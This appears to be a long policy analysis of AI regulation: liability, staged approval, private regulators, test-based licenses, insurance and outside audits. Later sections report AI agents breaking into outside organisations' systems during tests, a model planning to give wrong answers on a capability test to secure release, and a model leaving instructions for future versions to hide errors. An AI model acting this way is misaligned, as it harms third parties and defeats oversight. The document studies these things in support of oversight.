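*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator and a single developer that has already built an AI system. Releasing the system would benefit users but might harm other people to an unknown extent. In each of two periods, the developer chooses only its price and how many people to sell to. It can withdraw the system in the second period if the first goes badly. The regulator doesn't know how risky the developer thinks the system is, and the model assumes that the developer is at least as optimistic as the public.

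Suppose the system is worth $10 per period to each of a million potential users, and the developer can charge each of them the full $10. Each user causes either $4 or $44 of harm to other people per period. The regulator thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the harm is severe, so it expects 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 44 = $14 of harm per user, which is more than the $10 benefit. The developer thinks the chance is 10 percent, so it expects only $8 of harm.

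The simplest remedy is to charge the developer for whatever harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works perfectly if the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs, because the developer then weighs the same harms and benefits as society. In the example, however, even a charge of the right size fails because the developer expects less harm than the regulator does. It expects to collect $10 per user and pay $8, so it releases the system to everyone at once.

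Limited liability has a similar effect even when nobody disagrees about the risk. If the developer can't pay more than its revenue from sales, it pays at most $10 per user. A developer that shares the regulator's beliefs would then expect to pay only 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = $5.50, and it would also release the system immediately.

The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of $14. The developer would lose $4 on each user in the first period, so it wouldn't release the system to everyone. It might still release the system to some people to learn how harmful it is before the second period. But an optimistic developer expects good news from this test, so it values the test too highly and runs it on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. Asking wouldn't help, because a developer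 that admitted to being optimistic would owe more, so it would pretend to be pessimistic.

### Approval after a limited release

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise limits the developer to a test on a set number of users. In the second stage, the regulator uses the results to either approve the system for everyone or order the developer to withdraw it. The developer always wants to sell at least as many licenses as the regulator allows, so the regulator can set the limit without knowing what the developer believes.

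The right size for the test depends on how quickly it produces information. Suppose a test on m of the million users reveals the level of harm with probability (m / 1,000,000)^0.1, so that a test on 1 percent of them works 63 percent of the time. Each test user costs society $4 on balance. If the test works, there is a 75 percent chance that it finds mild harm, and releasing the system in the second period then gains $6 per user. A working test is therefore worth 0.75 × 6 = $4.50 for each of the million users. If both periods count equally, the best test is the one where an additional user adds as much in information as in cost:

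0.1 × 4.5 × (m / 1,000,000)^(−0.9) = 4.

The resulting test includes about 88,000 people and works 78 percent of the time. If it reveals nothing, the regulator still expects $14 of harm per user and refuses approval. The table compares the policies using the regulator's beliefs.

| Policy | Users in the first period | Expected net benefit over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | $0 |
| Charge for actual harm | 1,000,000 | $0.50 million |
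| Charge for expected harm | 108,000 | $3.17 million |
| Charge for expected harm, capped at revenue | 1,000,000 | $0.50 million |
| Two-stage rule | 88,000 | $3.18 million |

The charge for expected harm does almost as well as the two-stage rule in this example. The paper proves that such charges generally fall short of the best outcome, but it doesn't prove that the shortfall is large. The two policies differ more when the developer can't pay more than its revenue. Under the charge, it then pays $10 per test user instead of $14, so testing costs it nothing, and it releases the system to everyone. The two-stage rule avoids this problem because it limits sales directly instead of relying on the threat of a loss.

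The comparison also assumes that the regulator is right about the risk, since the paper measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's figure of 10 percent is correct, an immediate release with a charge for actual harm yields $7.4 million and the two-stage rule yields $4.4 million. The two-stage rule then leaves society $3 million worse off, slightly more than the $2.7 million society gains from it if the regulator is right.

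Another important assumption is that the developer can undo a release. If it can't, the regulator learns nothing from a test in time to act on it, and the best policy is to allow only systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. When developers can withdraw a release, they sometimes limit it voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example.

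The 2026 model has no hidden effort, because the system is already built and nothing the developer does can make it safer. In an earlier version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023, revised 2024), the developer also chose how innovative to make the system, and more innovation made harm more uncertain. Testing and approval did not guarantee an efficient result there, because the developer might choose the wrong level of innovation. The stronger claim in the 2026 version therefore depends on leaving out decisions that a developer makes before release, when it has many of its chances to cut corners.

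The second stage could still encourage some hidden effort. Suppose the regulator is right about the risk, but the developer can lower the chance of severe harm from 25 to 10 percent by training the system more carefully. If the regulator can't see this extra care and runs the same test, the developer's chance of approval rises from 59 to 71 percent, which is worth about $1.2 million in expected sales. Approval is then a form of outcome-tied relief, and a fairly good one, because it is based on results from 88,000 people instead of waiting for an accident. But it gives the developer no reason to prevent a disaster that a test of this size can't reveal.

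### Paying private regulators

A government may not have the staff to run such tests. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed regulatory markets for AI. The government would set targets for outcomes and license private regulators to enforce them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competing for this business would lead the regulators to find better and cheaper ways to detect danger.

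In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how the government should pay these private regulators. In their model, a regulator can be thorough, which costs it 1, or lax, which costs nothing. Only a thorough regulator can catch an unsafe company, which it does with some probability. The government can't tell which kind a regulator is, but AI companies can, and they decide how safe to be after finding out.

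Racing each other gives the companies a strong reason to cut corners. In one of the paper's examples, safety costs a company 1, and skipping it makes development 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out the company's winnings. A company that wins safely earns 100 per period of development, so two safe companies expect 100 / 2 − 1 = 49 each. If one of them cuts corners, it wins the race and expects 0.4 × 150 = 60. If both do, they expect only 30 each. Each company therefore gains by cutting corners, even though both would be better off if neither did.

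A thorough regulator can change this choice. Suppose it catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one, which leaves it a one in three chance of winning. Against a safe rival, the unsafe company now expects

0.4 × 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × (1/3) × 100 = 44.

This is less than the 49 a company could earn by being safe, so it takes care when the regulator is thorough, but it still cuts corners when the regulator is lax.

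Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying regulators. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

| How AI companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant payment, thorough regulator | Vigilant payment, lax regulator |
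|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row shows why bounties fail. Companies take care when they see that a regulator is thorough, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its costs. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because there would still be nobody to catch. Regulators then become lax, and companies go back to cutting corners.

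The vigilant payment rewards a thorough regulator for deterring unsafe behavior, even though it has no violations to report. It has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 in the example. If a lax regulator could also catch some unsafe companies, the payment would have to be larger, because the lax regulator would sometimes keep it. The required amount is

1 / (1 − p²),

where p is the lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. With p at 0.6, the payment would have to exceed about 1.56.

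Vigilant payments don't keep every regulator thorough. Bova and colleagues simulate 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Sometimes the companies become safe whatever the regulator does, as in the last row of the table. A lax regulator then earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2, so regulators become lax and unsafe companies return. A long period without violations thus weakens the oversight that produced it, much as the NRC gave Davis-Besse less attention because of the plant's green grades.

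The simulations suggest that thorough regulators should catch about 60 percent of unsafe companies. If they catch fewer, too many companies cut corners when society would prefer them to be safe, and if they catch more, companies slow down even when the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed. The 60 percent figure depends on a payment of 1.2, winnings of 100 per period, a penalty that halves a company's speed, and a learning rate of 0.02, which sets how readily regulators and companies copy successful peers, so it is not an estimate of how good real AI audits are or need to be. If a disaster would mainly harm people outside the companies, overregulation matters less and a higher detection rate is better.

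The result also depends on the government finding the cases that regulators miss. If it finds only a fraction v of them, a lax regulator whose clients are unsafe keeps its payment with probability 1 − v, so the payment must be at least 1 / v to make thoroughness worthwhile. If the government finds one in five, the payment must be at least 5. As with a developer's hidden effort, the required reward grows as neglect becomes harder to detect.

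Tying a private regulator's pay to outcomes works only if someone else keeps looking for unsafe companies. Bova and colleagues accept that regulatory markets need a government that can monitor AI companies itself. A government that waited for accidents would rarely catch a lax regulator whose clients posed only a small risk of disaster.

In the model, a government that inspected companies itself, with the same detection rate as private regulators, would deter more unsafe behavior. It would also slow companies down when the risk was low, while private regulators would tend to stop investing in inspections where they didn't deter anyone. Bova and colleagues count this tendency as an advantage of regulatory markets, because a government may not know how large the risk is. However, it is a disadvantage if a risk that looks low turns out to be high.

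### Making developers bet on a test

Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, and a regulator can use this by asking them to risk their own money. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can test a model only by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. The provider pays an entry fee and chooses from a menu of licenses. Each license gives it revenue from a share of the market, and the amount depends on a test result.

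The regulator needs a menu of licenses that keeps out providers whose models break the rules and attracts those whose models comply. No license can let a non-compliant provider expect to recover its fee, and at least one must let a compliant provider expect to profit.

Suppose a regulator requires a model to fail, by giving a harmful answer, on fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests. A license costs 90 and pays the provider 100 if the model refuses one harmful request chosen at random. A provider whose model fails 12 percent of the time would receive 88 on average, less than the fee, so it stays out. A provider whose model fails 5 percent of the time would receive 95, so it pays the fee. The regulator learns very little about the model from the single test, and much more from the provider's willingness to pay.

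Longer tests give good providers a larger advantage. Suppose the fee is still 90, but the license pays 740 if the model refuses 20 harmful requests in a row and nothing otherwise. Before the fee, a model with a 5 percent failure rate earns 265 on average, and one with a 12 percent rate earns 57. Even with the better model, the provider would lose its fee about two times in three, so a small or cautious company might stay out even though its model complies.

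Because the provider pays the fee up front, the regulator doesn't have to collect a penalty later from a company that may be unable to pay. The method could also work for fairly rare failures if the regulator can run enough tests. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 requests, a license could pay the provider 2.7 times the fee when its model handles 10,000 requests without a failure. A provider whose model fails at half the permitted rate would receive 1.6 times the fee on average, and one whose model fails at twice the permitted rate would receive 0.37 times the fee. But a regulator can't run 10,000 trials of a real catastrophe, and a test helps only if the model behaves the same way in it as it does with customers.

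Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can enforce a requirement this way if and only if the distributions of test results that violate it form a closed, convex set. "Closed" means that results exactly at the limit count as violations, as a 10 percent failure rate does in the example. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions that violate the requirement also violates it.

A rule that covers several dangers at once can fail the second condition. Suppose a model must fail on less than 10 percent of requests about cyberattacks and less than 10 percent of requests about biological weapons. One model fails on 14 percent of the cyberattack requests and 2 percent of the weapons requests, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. If the provider sends each request to one of the two models at random, the combined system fails on 8 percent of each kind of request and complies.

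A license based on a single request cannot separate the combined system from the two bad models, because its average payout for the combined system is halfway between its average payouts for the two models. If the combined system earns more than the fee, at least one of the bad models does too, so the regulator must either admit a model that breaks the rule or exclude a system that complies. The regulator could avoid this by licensing the two kinds of use separately, with a fee and a test for each.

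The method also can't enforce rules about things that don't show up in test results, such as how a provider trained its model. It deals mainly with a hidden type, the model's quality, not with hidden effort. A provider might improve a bad model to qualify, but Singh and colleagues point out that their conditions alone don't encourage anyone to do better than the rule requires. As a form of outcome-tied relief, staked capital suits frequent failures that a regulator can reproduce in a test. For everything else, the regulator also needs process evidence.

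### When one company builds the model and another uses it

Many companies use AI systems they did not build. A travel agency, for example, may buy access to a provider's language model and adapt it to answer customers. Safety then depends on both companies' effort, and a rule that applies to only one of them changes what the other does.

Laufer and colleagues (2025) model one provider and one downstream firm, and find that a weak safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the downstream firm. Suppose that without any rule the provider does 4 units of safety work and the firm adds 2, for a total of 6. If a regulator requires the firm's product to reach 5, the provider can cut its own work to 1, knowing that the firm must do the other 4. The product meets the standard, but its safety falls from 6 to 5. Suitable standards for both companies can raise safety.

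*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) studies a provider that sells access to its AI to several competing firms. The model covers everyday errors, such as an agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access, and the firms do their own additional training. More training data makes accidents less likely, but with diminishing returns.

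In the main version of the model, the firms bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for safer AI. But the provider has to share the benefit with them through bargaining, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

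In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment whether it applies to the provider or to the firms, although a strict one can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result in Laufer and colleagues' work to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Weak rules for downstream firms may therefore backfire in some markets but not others, and neither model shows which case is more common.

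Neither model includes hidden effort. Both assume the regulator can enforce its minimum, which in practice requires audits that work. In Tsoy's model, firms also know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a price. If they couldn't tell, the provider could skip some of the training and charge the same price until its customers noticed more accidents. The provider would then have less reason to invest than the model suggests, and a minimum that auditors couldn't check would do little to help.

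Supply chains also make it harder to decide whose record should earn relief. Accidents happen at downstream firms, so a careful firm could lose relief because a provider trained its model poorly. A regulator could instead count incidents across all of a provider's customers, which would give it much more data than any one firm's record. The regulator would still have to work out which incidents came from the model and which from how a customer had adapted it.

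### Premium discounts as private relief

Insurers can reward safety without any change to public rules by charging careful developers less. A premium discount is a private version of regulatory relief, and an insurer risks its own money if it gives one to a careless developer. In a December 2025 analysis of regulation by insurance, Trout examines when insurance makes companies safer and when it just makes them less worried about accidents. Trout offers a framework based on economic theory and past cases, not a formal model, but takes hidden effort seriously because moral hazard is the main objection to insurance.

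In the one-period model's example of a rare disaster, a developer can spend 3 to lower the chance of a disaster from 0.02 to 0.01. The disaster would do harm of 1,000, but the developer has assets of only 100. Without insurance, spending the 3 saves the developer an average of only 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it cuts corners.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full 1,000. Ignoring the insurer's other costs, an insurer that can see how careful the developer is would charge a careless developer at least 20 and a careful one at least 10. Care then saves the developer 10, so it takes care. If the insurer can't see how careful the developer is, care saves the developer nothing, and insurance makes things worse, as Shavell warned.

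A fair discount is the covered amount times the reduction in risk, so in this example the policy must cover at least 3 / 0.01 = 300 for the discount to pay for the care. Relief given for a record without a disaster must also be at least 300. An insurer can instead base its discount on an inspection, and with the audit from the earlier example, a discount of 6 is enough.

Insurers inspect developers only when they expect to gain from it. Suppose an inspection costs 2 and persuades the developer to take care. With cover of 1,000, the inspection reduces expected claims by 10, so it is worth the cost. With cover of 100, it saves only 1, so the insurer does better to skip it and charge a higher premium. Competition can also discourage inspections, because once a developer has passed one insurer's inspection, a rival can offer it the same discount. An insurer that doesn't understand a risk can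 exclude it, and Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

Trout therefore thinks insurance could make frontier developers safer but probably won't without government help. He suggests a narrow mandate that would require cover for catastrophic harm and leave routine losses to the market. He says the mandate should also steer developers toward a mutual or another specialized insurer. Such an insurer would have large potential losses and enough customers in one industry to justify hiring experts to inspect those customers.

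The mandate would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. A developer with a captive could meet the mandate while keeping the risk within its own corporate group. Any discount for safety would only move money within the group, and no outsider would have a financial reason to check whether the developer had earned it.

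## What outsiders can see inside AI companies

Insurers, auditors and regulators can reward a developer for safety only if they can see something that depends on how careful it is. Anyone can try a released model, read what the developer publishes about it, and count public incidents. Outsiders usually can't see how many people and how much computing power a developer devotes to safety, which tests it decided not to run, what it does with models it hasn't released, or how often something nearly went wrong.

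In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) running on experimental OpenAI models broke into other organizations' computers during the company's own tests. Someone who tested only OpenAI's public products would have learned little about how the company ran those experiments.

### How three incidents came to light

On 18 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had told to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened files that were not public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach only when OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from government emails. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, during a search through billions of old agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency's address for tips from the public.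 Agency staff saw the message about 36 hours later and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, or 84 in all. It said it spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged to him that the company's protocols were not good enough. A legal deadline could have made OpenAI report the breach sooner once it was discovered, but discovering it sooner would have required closer monitoring.

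OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI discovered the breach through a search it began only after a much larger incident in July.

From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This time the victim noticed the attack, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the agents' behavior and reasoning and published its own account the same month.

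California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says he has had much less success getting information from OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation in September, sent the company a subpoena later that month, and sued it on 16 November. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. No court has tested the allegations. If Bonta is right, METR learned more about the attack by agreement than California did with a subpoena.

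Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach about three months or more after it happened. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic began only in October to give it the kind of access that employees have, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

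A regulator who read the public record at the end of June would have found none of these incidents, although the Medicare breach and at least one of Anthropic's had already happened. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

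On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents faster. It puts incidents that affect another organization on a "Slow Track", and promises only a first notice "as soon as possible". Companies have good reasons not to publicize a weakness before the victim has fixed it, but those reasons don't justify a delay in telling the victim. A regulator could require private notice within days and still let the company wait before telling the public.

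### Why incident counts mislead

Suppose a careful developer averages two serious incidents a year and a careless one averages four. Incidents happen independently, and the regulator grants relief to any developer with no more than three in a year. The careful developer then gets relief about 86 percent of the time and the careless one about 43 percent. This rule distinguishes careful from careless developers nearly as well as the audit in the one-period model, but only if both developers are the same size and find all their incidents.

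| Developer | Incidents per year | Share it finds | Incidents on record | Chance of relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 100% | 2 | 86% |
| Careless | 4 | 100% | 4 | 43% |
| Careful, with twice as many agents | 4 | 100% | 4 | 43% |
| Careful, searches hard | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 89% |
| Careless, searches little | 4 | 40% | 1.6 | 92% |

A careful developer that doubles its number of agents has the same record as a careless one that doesn't. The regulator could correct for this by counting incidents per agent. If it allowed a developer with twice as many agents up to six incidents, a careful one would get relief 89 percent of the time and a careless one 31 percent. The larger developer would be easier to judge because it produces more data. But the regulator would need to know how many agents each company runs, and agents differ widely. One that works for a week with internet access has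 many more chances to do harm than one that answers a single question.

Differences in how thoroughly companies search for incidents are harder to correct. In the last two rows of the table, the careless developer has twice as many incidents as the careful one but is still slightly more likely to get relief. A penalty for hiding incidents doesn't help, because a company can't hide an incident it never found. If relief depends on the incident count, a developer can save money and improve its record by monitoring less, without lying about anything it found.

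Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. That number depends partly on how thoroughly OpenAI searched its old records. If it had never looked, OpenAI would have a shorter list without being any safer. A long list can come from many incidents, a thorough search, or both, so this one doesn't show that OpenAI was careful. The company's spokesman complained that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. To compare OpenAI with its competitors, a regulator would have to know how hard each of them had searched.

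Like the test of banks' risk models, a simple count of incidents ignores severity. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days but counts as one incident, and the Medicare breach presumably counts as another.

Delays in finding and reporting incidents also make a developer's safety record look better. If every incident took 84 days to come out, as the Medicare breach did, only about 77 percent of a year's incidents would be known when the year ended. The careless developer's chance of relief would rise from 43 to 63 percent. The regulator could avoid most of this error by waiting a few months before deciding, provided the delays aren't even longer.

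To estimate how many incidents a company misses, regulators could have an outside reviewer search the same records. Suppose the company's monitors find 20 incidents and the reviewer, working separately, finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The company found two-thirds of the reviewer's incidents, so if it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 30. The estimate is too low if some incidents are so subtle that both searches tend to miss them. But the share a company finds is more useful than the raw count, because the company can raise it only by searching better.

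### What tests of a model can miss

Testing a model directly should be quicker than waiting for incidents, but the results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some models can recognize that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the danger to Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected a test and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. A model could do something similar without having wishes or consciousness, if training has made it behave differently when it detects a test.

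In one example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before releasing it. The company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it sometimes writes insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned assistant did this 1 percent of the time in every situation, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all the tests, so a perfect result would be almost conclusive evidence that the assistant is not misaligned. If a misaligned assistant could always tell a test from real use and behaved well in tests, it would pass every time, and the company would learn nothing from the result.

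The table adds two cases in between. The assistant behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and writes insecure code in 1 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize.

| Share of tests it recognizes | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

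If an assistant recognizes 99 percent of its tests, it would have to pass about 100,000 of them to give the company as much confidence as it would get from 1,000 passed tests of an assistant that recognizes none. Making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work would usually help more than adding tests of the same kind.

Kovařík and colleagues cite an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 first planned to give wrong answers in a test of its biology knowledge, because a high score would have prevented its release. It then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. Their evidence ends in mid-2025. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, has since worked with OpenAI and found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.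 OpenAI also found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. These findings make it risky to grant relief on test results alone, though they don't show how often a model's good results are misleading. The menu of licenses that Singh and colleagues propose has the same weakness, since a model that recognized the tests could earn its provider an undeserved license.

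Developers also choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies for breaking safety promises, gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its rules to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the group that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had run additional tests that confirmed the model was safe to launch. Outsiders had no results from which to judge those tests.

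xAI's rules barred it from releasing any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty benchmark. A week after publishing them, it released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just inside the limit at 49 percent. That could be a coincidence, or xAI could have worked on that particular score until the model passed.

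### Rules that companies write for themselves

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, specifies which safeguards a model needs at each capability level. Gallagher argues that the High classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself works against its users or developer. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

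OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy. A model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to do harm without a person's help, so it may need fewer safeguards against its own misbehavior. But if OpenAI couldn't reliably measure the model's ability to work alone, it couldn't show that the model lacked it. A cautious company would have applied the safeguards until it could. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

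An incident record wouldn't have settled the dispute either, because the question was whether OpenAI had taken a precaution. The dispute also shows how much a safe harbor for companies that follow their own rules would depend on the wording of those rules. A company that expected relief for compliance would have a reason to write vague rules, or rules it already met.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety rules, has described similar pressure inside the company. Under those rules, Anthropic might have had to slow down if a model crossed certain thresholds, even as its competitors continued. Karnofsky says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

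Gallagher therefore doubts that auditing alone would help, since an auditor who checks a company against weak rules will truthfully report that it complied. She wants an independent body to write the standards, as already happens in American corporate accounting. Dean Ball, whose plan for certified developers inspired several bills, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Both could be right if technical experts wrote the rules but did not work for the companies that had to follow them.

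### Evaluators inside the companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and assess mainly a particular system at the lower levels, but rely less on the company and examine the whole organization at the higher ones. Brundage and colleagues equate Level 1 with the best practice at the time and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors at Level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

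Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might examine the inner workings of models, training methods, governance records and how a company divides its computing power, and interview staff. The computing data and interviews could reveal hidden effort most directly, by showing how much a developer devotes to safety and whether its engineers wanted tests that it never ran. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and want them to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. By that standard, a two-year waiver based on one audit would long outlast the evidence for it. Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo and other groups that assess AI companies, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in promoting audits.

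Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a company for a period. The table lists the terms of four arrangements, as reported by CNA (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*), NDTV (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*) and UA.News.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits | What it can publish |
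|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | One researcher from each group, accompanied on site | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI removed |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, and objections to anything Anthropic removes |
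| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | A single topic | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Evidence on whether models secretly work against their developer | Agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Its conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence it shows |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

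OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

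Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavorable. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

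How much these limits matter depends on what an evaluator is trying to find out. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own monitors missed. The run's records will probably be more useful for this than conversations with staff. But to find out whether managers cut a test short to meet a release date, an evaluator needs to talk freely to the people who ran it.

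During a short visit in the summer, METR and Redwood found several new flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The visit is evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses a developer has missed, even with limited time and supervised access.

At present, a developer doesn't lose regulatory relief if an evaluator criticizes it. If relief depended on the evaluator's verdict, the developer would have much more reason to look for a lenient one. Suppose developers can hire three auditors like the one in the one-period model and show the regulator only the best result. The careless developer then passes 78 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, and the expected relief needed to encourage care rises from 5.4 to 13.9. This makes the audit a worse test than the record of frequent incidents,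 for which the expected relief needed was 8.0.

To keep developers from shopping for favorable audits, Brundage and colleagues propose standard audit terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A regulator could also choose the auditor, or require developers to disclose every audit they begin.

### Whistleblowers and legal powers

Employees can reveal things outside the scope of an evaluator's contract, such as a warning that managers ignored. Protecting whistleblowers also makes it riskier for a company to hide an incident. If five employees know about one, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. In the earlier example of a firm hiding incidents, a 36 percent chance of discovery was enough to make honesty and care worthwhile.

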